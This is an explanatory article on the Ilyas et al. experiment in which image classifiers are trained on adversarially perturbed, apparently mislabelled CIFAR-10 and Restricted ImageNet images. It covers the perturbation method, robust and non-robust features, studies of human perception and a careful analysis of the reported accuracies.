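# Training on adversarially relabelled images that look mislabelled to humans

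## What question was the experiment designed to answer?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make a highly accurate classifier return the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made such changes to the pictures in a training collection so that an existing classifier gave each one a label the researchers had chosen. They then stored that label with the picture. To a person the collection looks full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. New classifiers trained only on such pictures still labelled 63.3% and 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly in two versions of the experiment, where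 guessing gives 10%.

The experiment was designed to explain how the small changes themselves work. They might exploit accidental faults in a particular classifier, or they might alter real information about what a picture shows that classifiers use and people do not perceive. Training on labels that look wrong to people is a way to tell these possibilities apart.

### Classifiers and the two datasets

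A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each of three colours. The classifiers in this experiment are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that turn pixel values into a probability for every class. Training sets the parameters using a loss function, which measures how far the network's output for a picture is from the picture's label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. The training program computes how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient) and shifts the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure uses only pictures and labels, so a network that trains on wrong labels will fit the wrong labels.

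A network can fit its training set by memorising it or by learning coincidences in it. This failure is called overfitting. Researchers therefore judge a network on a test set, a batch of pictures it was not trained on.

The MIT researchers used two image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. Restricted ImageNet is a simplified form of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and has nine broad classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. "Dog" combines 118 of the original ImageNet classes, while "cat" combines only five. The researchers simplified ImageNet because networks that resist perturbations were hard to train on the whole of it and took a lot of computation. With correct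 labels and ordinary training, their networks reached 95.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and 96.6% on the Restricted ImageNet test set.

### Adversarial perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the weakness in deep networks. They took a correctly classified image, picked a different class, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network answer with that class. Such a change is a targeted adversarial perturbation, and the chosen class is its target class. Later work mostly turns the search around. It fixes in advance how large the change may be, and looks for the image within that limit which the network assigns most strongly to the target:

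$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', t)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $t$ the target class and $L$ the loss of the network under attack, which in the relabelling experiment is the source classifier. The double bars denote straight-line (L2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits this distance. For CIFAR-10 the MIT group set $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 pixel values, that is a change of about 0.009 in each, or slightly more than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

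No practical method finds the exact minimum for a neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from the original image and repeats one step:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x_k - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(x_k, t)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_k, t)\|_2}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in pixel space that increases the loss for the target class fastest. PGD moves the image a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the opposite direction to make the target class more probable. If the image is then more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it to the nearest point within that limit. Training also uses gradients to reduce a loss, but here the image changes while the model's parameters stay fixed.

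Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how good this approximation is in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, capping the change to any single pixel value. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses.

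### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the given images small. It takes no account of what happens a short distance away from them. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

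PGD approximates the inner maximization, which selects the worst perturbation $\delta$ from the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$. The outer minimization adjusts the network to withstand that perturbation. Adversarial training keeps the correct label $y$ throughout, whereas the relabelling experiment also trains on perturbed images but labels them with the target class.

In the MIT group's tests on CIFAR-10, a network with standard training classified 95.25% of clean test images correctly, 4.49% when an attacker had a perturbation budget of 0.25, and none at 0.5. An adversarially trained network scored 90.83%, 82.48% and 70.90%. Adversarial training can therefore make a network much more resistant to attack on these images, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points. Any explanation of adversarial perturbations has to account for both the resistance and the lost accuracy.

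### What researchers believed before 2019

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues noted in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that there was no agreed explanation for adversarial examples. The ideas of the time are now mostly of historical interest, but the experiment is hard to understand without them.

Overfitting was an early suspected cause of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that there were "pockets" of error, each so improbable that random sampling would almost never hit one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. Tanay and Griffin (2016) gave a more specific explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Natural images occupy only a thin sheet in the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes of images on the sheet correctly and still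 be tilted so far that it lies almost flat against the sheet, so a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. The tilt doesn't reduce accuracy if it follows a direction in which natural images hardly vary. In their experiments with linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum of pixel values, stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) reduced the effect.

Szegedy and colleagues observed early on that perturbations computed for one network also fooled a good share of other networks, even ones trained on a separate set of images. Overfitting does not easily explain this, because accidents of one training set should not recur in another.

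*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values has weights of average size $m$, shifting every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum will increase it by $\varepsilon m n$. With thousands of pixels, shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the output. The paper argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them. Fast attacks based on this idea worked, which persuaded many people. But Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the original sum also grows with $n$, so the relative change need not grow. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gave further evidence against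 the linear explanation. It found strong nonlinearity even very close to an input, and more of it in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

A third group of explanations was based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was only 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. They also proved that any model that misclassifies a small constant fraction of the sphere must have errors close to most points.

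*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) extended the argument to real images. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of copies of a CIFAR-10 image after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, its nearest error lies about 0.23 from the original. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, more than twenty times farther, because the image has 3,072 dimensions. Neural networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this prediction. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the link to noise does not explain why the networks are sensitive to noise, and that geometry cannot be the full explanation if adversarial training produces reasonably resistant networks on the same images.

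Under all of these accounts, a perturbation towards "cat" could have nothing to do with cats. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a 2019 reply to critics, the same MIT group (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues) wrote that most researchers saw brittleness as an inherent shortcoming of the models and expected it to lessen as models improved.

### World 1 and World 2

The MIT group framed the question as a choice between two hypothetical worlds. In World 1, perturbations exploit quirks of a model that carry no information about natural images. Engstrom and colleagues give a simplified example in which a classifier puts a large weight on a quantity computed from the pixels that does not track the class of natural images. Raising that quantity slightly produces one answer, and lowering it slightly produces the other.

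In World 2, the classifier relies on signals that do help to classify natural images, and the perturbation reverses them. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example. Photographs of planes usually have a blue background, so blueness is real evidence of a plane. A perturbation that makes the classifier label a dog as a plane may well make the picture slightly bluer.

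Suppose someone perturbs an image of a dog towards "cat", labels it "cat", and does the same for a whole training set, choosing the target classes at random. A new network trained from scratch on this set has to learn what the images labelled "cat" have in common. Their visible content barely helps, since dogs, ships and trucks all appear under that label about equally often, so the network has to learn from the perturbations. In World 1 it will learn the quirk, which is unrelated to the class in unperturbed photographs, so it should score about 10% (chance) on the clean CIFAR-10 test set. In World 2 it should score above chance, because it will have learned something that real cats also exhibit.

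Success rules out the view that all perturbations are mere quirks, but some could still be. Engstrom and colleagues expressly do not claim that none are, and Nakkiran argues that both worlds are real. Even the weaker conclusion matters in practice. If World 1 were the whole truth, better models might simply turn out to be robust. If World 2 is even partly true, a model without any faults in the ordinary sense would remain open to attack for as long as it used every signal that improves its accuracy.

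### Useful, robust and non-robust features

To make "signal" precise, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over natural images. They treat the case of two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if, for some positive $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho .$$

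In words: multiply the feature's value by the correct label and average over natural images. The result is positive when the feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. A useful feature is robustly useful if, for some positive $\gamma$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma .$$

A feature is robust if it remains correlated with the label, on average, even after an adversary picks the most damaging permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each image. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation with the label on the unperturbed images, but an adversary can reverse that correlation.

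A simple case shows what separates the two kinds of feature. Suppose a feature measures an image's position along one straight direction in pixel space, and natural images vary along that direction with standard deviation $s$. Rescaling the feature to variance one divides it by $s$, so a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can shift it by $\varepsilon/s$, and the second average equals the first minus $\varepsilon/s$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $s = 5$, the reduction is 0.1, so a feature that predicts the label well can still be robust. With $s = 0.1$, the reduction is 5. The first average can never exceed 1, so a feature this faint can't be robust, however well it predicts the label.

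In this framework, a classifier takes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the label from the sign of the sum. Standard training uses any feature that correlates with the label, whether robust or non-robust. Adversarial training distinguishes between the two, because relying on a feature that an adversary can reverse raises the worst-case loss.

The definitions have drawn fair criticism. Nakkiran calls them vacuous because they allow any function to be a feature, so every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on all natural data and differs only off the data. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) builds a related counterexample by adding a useless, fragile quantity to a useful, robust one. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, though its fragile part does not help predict the class. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework allows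 such mixtures but argue that their experiment rules them out. If networks relied on them, a perturbation would reverse only the useless part. In the version of the experiment where all images of one class receive the same wrong label, the new classifier would then learn to associate the useful part with that wrong label and would fail on clean test images.

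## How are the relabelled images made, and what do people see in them?

Ilyas and colleagues built both of their relabelled training sets with the same short algorithm. It takes each image from an ordinary, correctly labelled training set, makes a slightly altered copy, and labels the copy according to a fixed rule. It does not use the test set.

### The algorithm

1. Train the source classifier on the original images and correct labels, using standard training. Here it was a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers with 50 layers.
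2. For each training image $x$ with correct class $y$, pick a target class $t$.
3. Starting from $x$, run PGD to lower the source classifier's loss for $t$, staying within the perturbation budget.
4. Put the perturbed image into the new training set with $t$ as its label.

The settings differed between the two image collections only in the budget:

| | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
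| Perturbation budget (L2) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Length of each PGD step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Number of steps | 100 | 100 |

With steps of 0.1, PGD can reach the edge of the CIFAR-10 budget after five steps. It uses the remaining steps to search for images with lower loss within the same limit. On Restricted ImageNet, it needs at least 30 steps to reach the edge. The same researchers used only seven steps for adversarial training. Extra steps add much more computation there because adversarial training computes new perturbations throughout training, while the relabelling algorithm perturbs each image only once.

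For example, the source classifier might give a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog a probability of 0.98 for "dog" and 0.001 for "cat". If the target is "cat", the loss starts at $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9. Once PGD has raised the probability of "cat" to 0.99, the loss is down to 0.01. The picture then goes into the new training set labelled "cat", although it still looks like the same dog.

The algorithm stores the target label without checking that the source classifier's prediction has changed. According to Ilyas and colleagues, though, the source classifier strongly assigns every finished image to its target class.

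### Two rules for choosing the target

The random rule draws $t$ uniformly from all the classes, which gives the random-target set. The dog in the example is as likely to be labelled "dog" as "cat", "truck" or any other class. About one in ten CIFAR-10 images (5,000 of the 50,000) therefore keep their correct label, as do about one in nine on Restricted ImageNet. PGD perturbs these images too, which makes the source classifier more confident of their correct class.

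The random-target set is not entirely mislabelled, because a uniform draw gives each label, including "dog", to about 500 of the 5,000 dog pictures. This matters because it leaves the labels with no information about what the pictures visibly show. If the draw excluded the correct class, every label would be wrong, but a new classifier could learn that pictures of dogs are never labelled "dog". The random rule does not use $y$, so the correct labels influence this set only through the source classifier.

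The deterministic rule gives every image of one class the same target:

$$t = (y + 1) \bmod C$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, numbered from 0 to $C-1$, and "mod $C$" sends the last class back to the first. Dogs are class 5 in CIFAR-10 and frogs are class 6, so every dog, including the one in the example, is labelled "frog". Trucks, class 9, are labelled "airplane", class 0. Every label in this deterministic-target set is wrong, but the visible content predicts it perfectly, because all 5,000 images labelled "frog" show dogs. A new classifier could fit the "frog" label just by learning what dogs look like, which makes this set the harder test.

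On Restricted ImageNet, the same rule relabels dogs as "cats", cats as "frogs" and insects, the last class on the list, as "dogs". The classes are very unequal in size. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the collection, and so roughly 58% of the images. More than half of the deterministic-target set is therefore dogs labelled "cat". The random rule gives each of the nine labels to about a ninth of the images, regardless of what they show.

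### How large are the changes?

If a perturbation spreads evenly over all $n$ pixel values of an image, the budget allows each of them to change by

$$a = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For CIFAR-10, this is about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels. A Restricted ImageNet picture has 150,528 values at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, so the average change is $3/\sqrt{150528}$, which is about 0.008, or 2.0 levels. This is slightly smaller than for CIFAR-10 because the budget is six times as large but is spread over 49 times as many values, which divides the average change by the square root of 49, or seven.

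The budget also allows uneven changes. A budget of 0.5 would allow changing one pixel value by half the full brightness range, if all the others stayed the same. With a budget of 3, an attacker could turn three pixels from black to white. PGD changes nearly all the values at once, but by different amounts.

Changes of equal L2 distance can also differ in how visible they are. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), researchers asked 42 people to find the point at which a perturbed image first looked different from the original, for perturbations in several directions. If people judged by L2 distance, the smallest noticeable change would be equally long in every direction, but its length varied. The other common measures of pixel distance failed the same test. The figure of two brightness levels is therefore only a rough guide to how visible the changes are, and it can't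 replace testing with people.

### Do people still see the original class?

Ilyas and colleagues claim that people still recognise the original class, so the new label looks "simply incorrect" to them. They also make the stronger claim that the images contain no visible information that would help a person predict the new label. They base both claims on the small size of the perturbations and on printed samples of images before and after perturbation. They report no experiment in which people labelled the images, although one would be easy to run because the CIFAR-10 versions are public. Evidence about what people see in them therefore has to come from studies of similar images.

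Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, came closest to the conditions of the relabelling experiment. They used the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, computed perturbations from ResNet-50 networks and measured them in L2 distance over 150,528 pixel values. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine classes. Perturbations from a network with standard training did not make people more likely to choose the target class, even at budgets up to 30, ten times the budget of the relabelled images. These perturbations also had very little effect on how often people reported the original class.

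At a budget of 30, the best perturbations from adversarially trained networks led people to choose the target class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Changes of that size can therefore alter what people see, but the networks with standard training did not produce changes that had this effect. The relabelling experiment used a source classifier with standard training and a far smaller budget.

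The same difference may explain an apparently opposite result. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks produce images that fool people, so that the original label no longer matches what people see. The paper studied networks trained for robustness, and perturbations made with that kind of network also affected what people saw in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. The finding is still a reason not to assume that every image perturbed within a conventional budget keeps its visible class.

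In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), researchers slightly perturbed ImageNet photographs, in at most ten steps of 0.001, and asked crowd workers about the networks' new answers. At least four out of five workers agreed with the network in 22% of cases. The researchers' explanation is that many of the photographs are ambiguous, and the perturbation shifts the network's answer to something else that is really in the picture. ImageNet has 1,000 narrow classes, so a photograph can easily fit two of them. This explanation fits the relabelled images from Restricted ImageNet less well, because far fewer photographs fit two of its nine broad classes and the relabelling algorithm picks its targets without regard to what else a picture contains.

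More time to look does not seem to change what people see by much. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that people made relatively few mistakes when they labelled single perturbed images directly, even when each pixel value could change by up to 16 brightness levels. In another test, they allowed 32 levels and gave about 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The participants chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the perturbed images, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbations were turned upside down, which makes them almost harmless to networks. The researchers accept that some of this difference may come from the perturbation covering up important parts of the image. Even with changes around fifteen times the average in the relabelled images, people mostly named the animal in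 the original photograph.

Together, these studies make it very likely that people would call most of the changed labels wrong. The direct evidence is better for Restricted ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, where the pictures are only 32 pixels wide and may be harder to recognise even unaltered.

### Can people pick up any trace of the target class?

A person can be sure that a picture shows a dog and still find it slightly more cat-like than another picture of the same dog. To detect such weak effects, researchers need a test that people can't answer just by recognizing what the image obviously shows.

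In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues limited how long people could look at the images. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes such as cat and dog. They made the perturbations using ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. The perturbations changed each pixel value by up to 32 brightness levels, which was enough for people to notice. Participants made more mistakes with these perturbations than with the same ones turned upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues later put the increase at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

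Elsayed and colleagues added trials in which neither answer was correct, because more mistakes could simply mean that the perturbation had degraded the picture. For example, they might perturb a picture of an airplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target more than half the time in all three groups of classes, so the perturbation influenced which wrong answer they gave. The budget in these trials was 40 levels. The researchers noted that the images generally did not fool people who had no time limit.

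Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and asked a question such as which one looked more like a cat. In the most informative version, one image was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck", while the original photograph showed neither. At 2 levels, people picked the image perturbed towards the class in the question on 52% of trials, where guessing gives 50%. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%. The human effect was small but statistically reliable, with 389 participants, and it grew with the budget.

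The smallest of these budgets is almost the same as the one for the relabelled images. The pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, so changing every value by 2 levels gives an L2 distance of about 3.5, compared with 3 for Restricted ImageNet. But these perturbations came from six networks together, and the researchers made them survive rotating, rescaling and shifting the image. Elsayed and colleagues had observed in one example that a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked markedly less like a dog when they used fewer networks. The perturbations in the relabelled images came from one network and were not made to survive such changes, so 52% is probably too high an estimate for them. That figure also comes from direct comparisons, while a person who sees a single relabelled picture has nothing to compare it with.

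### Guessing what the network answered

Researchers can also look for a trace of the target class by telling people that a network gave an image a surprising label and asking them to guess the label. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did this in eight experiments with 1,800 online participants and reported strong agreement between people and machines. Most of the experiments used either abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects or pictures with clearly visible alterations.

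One experiment with handwritten digits resembles the relabelling experiment more closely, because people could still see the original content. The digits came from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which tested samples of this kind on 349 people and found that the great majority remained recognisable. Zhou and Firestone instead asked people which digit they would choose if their first impression were not allowed. They reported that 89% of participants identified the network's answer more often than chance.

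That figure counts everyone who did better than chance, however slightly. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement instead. For the digits it was 16%, compared with 11% for guessing. In an experiment with 48 possible labels, Zhou and Firestone had counted 88% of participants as agreeing with the network, but the average participant agreed on only 10% of the images. By Zhou and Firestone's method, 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing. For photographs with a small disturbance in one corner, agreement was much higher, at 73% compared with 50% for guessing, but those disturbances sometimes look like tiny pictures of the target class.

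People should find it easier to see the network's label in the digits than in the relabelled images, because the attack altered as many as 14% of the digits' pixels, often in prominent places. Even so, they did only slightly better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues also made images that looked like television static but that networks classified confidently, and found that people matched these to the networks' labels no better than chance.

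Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could read the target from tiny changes spread over every pixel, like those in the relabelled images. They suggested that the obstacle may be the eye's limited sharpness and contrast sensitivity, and may have little to do with how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues objected that eyesight cannot be the main reason people and networks disagree, because networks also fail on changes that people see and ignore, such as a different colour or pose. Both points can be right. Eyesight is plausibly part of the explanation for changes that average two brightness levels, but a person with better eyes might still not find the pattern meaningful.

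To make adversarial perturbations visible, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, showed them to people without the photographs. They computed perturbations for 200 photographs on 270 networks, with ten noisy copies of each photograph, and averaged the results. They then reversed and amplified each average. Twelve people chose from 20 classes and were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The 80.7% excludes the best and worst score for each group of images.

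However, these people recognised the original class. The perturbations had no target and worked largely by subtracting parts of the object in the photograph, so reversing them made the object visible. Averaging was also essential, because perturbations from one network were so noisy that a separate test network identified the class in only 5.5% of cases, close to chance. Each relabelled image contains a perturbation from a single network, unamplified and mixed into a photograph, so the result gives little reason to expect people to see the target there.

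### Are robust features the ones people see?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that because the perturbation is small, the robust features of a perturbed dog image must still indicate "dog". As support, they add that people still recognise the dog. The claim follows from their definition of a robust feature, but human recognition supports it only if robust features are roughly the features that people use.

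In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of networks, drawn from four adversarially trained ones, gave conflicting answers. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network's answer matched a person's choice about half the time on the pictures made to set it against another network, which is no better than guessing. The majority answer of other people matched that choice at least 85% of the time. These figures do not describe ordinary photographs, because the pictures were designed to provoke disagreement. The results still show that a network can resist small perturbations and rely on different features from those people use. Robust features may therefore include some that people do not notice, and asking people what they see in the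 relabelled images cannot show whether such features help a new classifier.

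## How accurate are the resulting classifiers?

Ilyas and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50, the same design as the source classifier, on each relabelled set and then tested it on the clean test set. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the network assigns the highest probability to the true class. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, the true class is "dog", even if every dog in the training set was labelled "frog".

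| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Deterministic-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Most of these classifiers are poor by ordinary standards. On CIFAR-10, the random-target network makes almost eight times as many errors as the network trained with correct labels, and the deterministic-target network makes twelve times as many. The random-target network on Restricted ImageNet does best, losing less than nine percentage points of accuracy. The paper gives a single figure for each set, with no range over repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random starting parameters.

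### CIFAR-10 against chance

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class. Because the classes are equally large, every rule that ignores the picture has the same expected accuracy. If a rule answers class $k$ with probability $q_k$, it is right on average

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} q_k \cdot \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{10}$$

of the time, whether it always answers "cat" or spreads its answers evenly. A new classifier therefore can't beat 10% by favouring some labels over others.

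The choice of test images adds little uncertainty. With $n$ test images and accuracy $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about half a percentage point here, so the 95% range is about one point either side. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives the same limit for a test set of this size. Both networks trained on relabelled images score more than 30 points above chance. The network trained on correct labels beats chance by 85.3 points. The random-target network achieves about 62% of that advantage and the deterministic-target network about 40%.

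On the deterministic-target set, a network that learned only what the training pictures visibly show would score close to zero, below even the 10% baseline, because it would call every dog a "frog" and every frog a "horse". The new classifier makes some of these errors, as its score on shifted labels confirms.

### Restricted ImageNet and its many dogs

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because the classes differ greatly in size. If the test set has the same proportions as the class list, a program that always answers "dog" would score 58%, only about 6 points below the 64.4% for the deterministic-target set.

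Whether this matters depends on whether the researchers balanced the classes, and the paper doesn't mention balancing. The documentation of robustness, the code library that the MIT group released, defines Restricted ImageNet only by its ranges of original ImageNet classes and lists no option to balance it. A guide to the same library, *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, offers balanced versions of five other groupings, which cut every class down to the size of the smallest. Balancing Restricted ImageNet this way would leave about as many dogs as frogs, which make up only three of the original classes, and would discard nearly 90% of the images. An unbalanced test set is therefore very likely, although the documentation doesn't record the experiment itself.

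The next table shows what that implies, assuming that each original ImageNet class contributes the same number of images, which is only roughly true of the training images.

| Class | Original ImageNet classes | Share of test images | Share of labels in the deterministic-target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 118 | 58.1% | 9.9% |
| Cat | 5 | 2.5% | 58.1% |
| Frog | 3 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Turtle | 5 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
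| Bird | 21 | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| Primate | 18 | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Fish | 9 | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| Crab | 4 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Insect | 20 | 9.9% | 2.0% |

A new classifier could not reach 58% accuracy just by copying the label frequencies in either training set. With the deterministic-target set, always answering "cat", the most common label, would score 2.5%, and guessing labels in proportion to their frequency would score about 9%. In the random-target set, all nine labels are equally common, so guessing in proportion would score 11%.

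A network could still reach 58% by accident. Suppose it learned only quirks of the source classifier, and all unperturbed photographs looked alike to it in that respect. It would then give every test image the same answer, and that answer might happen to be "dog". Both Restricted ImageNet results are above 58%, and the 6-point margin of the lower one is too large for sampling error in a test set of this size. (The standard ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs per original class, which would make 10,150 test images here.)

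Some arithmetic shows how much the overall figures reveal about the other eight classes. If $d$ is the accuracy on dogs and $r$ the accuracy on all other animals, then

$$0.581\,d + 0.419\,r = \text{overall accuracy}.$$

The random-target network is 87.9% accurate overall, so even if it recognises every dog, its accuracy $r$ on the other animals must be at least 71%. It has clearly learned to recognise several kinds of animal. The deterministic-target network is 64.4% accurate overall, so $r$ could be as low as 15% if it recognises every dog. If it were instead right about every other animal, it would still have to recognise 39% of the dogs.

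That lower limit for dogs is remarkable, because every dog in the training set had the label "cat". But Ilyas and colleagues do not report accuracy for each class, and it is unclear from the overall figure whether the network is good at all nine classes or mainly at dogs. CIFAR-10 is therefore the safer basis for conclusions about the deterministic-target set, although its scores are lower.

The two columns of the main table are also not directly comparable. Restricted ImageNet has more and larger images, broader classes and a different perturbation budget, any of which could help explain its higher scores.

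### Training settings

Someone who trains a network has to choose several settings that the training procedure does not learn by itself, called hyperparameters. Ilyas and colleagues used a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values. They varied four settings:

- the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters (0.1, 0.05 or 0.01)
- the batch size, the number of images that each step averages over (128 or 256)
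- whether to cut the learning rate to a tenth during training
- whether to use data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training pictures, typically by mirroring or shifting them.

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations for each training set. They kept two further settings fixed: momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, at 0.9, and weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, at 0.0005. The search led to different settings for each of the four relabelled sets:

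| Training set | Learning rate | Batch size | Learning-rate drop | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random-target | 0.01 | 128 | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, deterministic-target | 0.1 | 128 | Yes | No |
| Restricted ImageNet, random-target | 0.01 | 256 | No | No |
| Restricted ImageNet, deterministic-target | 0.05 | 256 | No | No |

Three of the four networks were trained without augmentation, although researchers normally use it on CIFAR-10 because it improves accuracy. A possible reason is that mirroring or shifting a picture also mirrors or shifts the perturbation, which may make a faint pattern harder to learn. The paper does not discuss this.

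The two CIFAR-10 results, which are almost 20 points apart, come from training runs that differed in more than the labelling rule. The learning rates differed by a factor of ten, and only one run used augmentation. Choosing settings that suit each training set is a reasonable way to compare what a network can learn from each, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be with identical settings.

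### How can anyone choose the settings?

A grid search needs a score for each combination of settings. Researchers normally hold back part of the training set as a validation set, pick the settings that do best on it, and use the test set only once, at the end. They can also use the validation set to decide when to stop training.

This doesn't work for the relabelled sets. Suppose someone holds back 5,000 images of the deterministic-target set for validation. A network that has learned only from visible content would be nearly perfect on those images but get almost nothing right on the clean test set, so choosing by validation score could select the wrong network. With the random-target set, a network could do well on the held-back images by recognising quirks of the source classifier that don't help with ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues write that they did not stop training early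 because a validation set made of relabelled images does not predict accuracy on the real test set.

The same objection applies to choosing hyperparameters, but the paper does not specify which images the grid search used to score them. In a Reddit discussion of the paper, Andrew Ilyas (andrew_ilyas) said that the group had done nothing like cross-validation (scoring candidates on held-back data) to select its models, and concluded that test-set accuracy measured generalisation directly. This is hard to reconcile with a search over 24 combinations. The search relied either on a score the group considered uninformative, such as accuracy on relabelled images, or on clean images with correct labels, for which the clean test set is the obvious candidate.

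If they did use the test set, the best of the 24 scores would be slightly too high, because it would partly reflect luck. If all 24 networks were equally good and their scores differed only by independent sampling errors of half a point, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about one point on average. In practice, all the networks would be tested on the same 10,000 images, so their errors would be correlated and the excess would be even smaller, too small to explain the difference between 10% and 43.7%.

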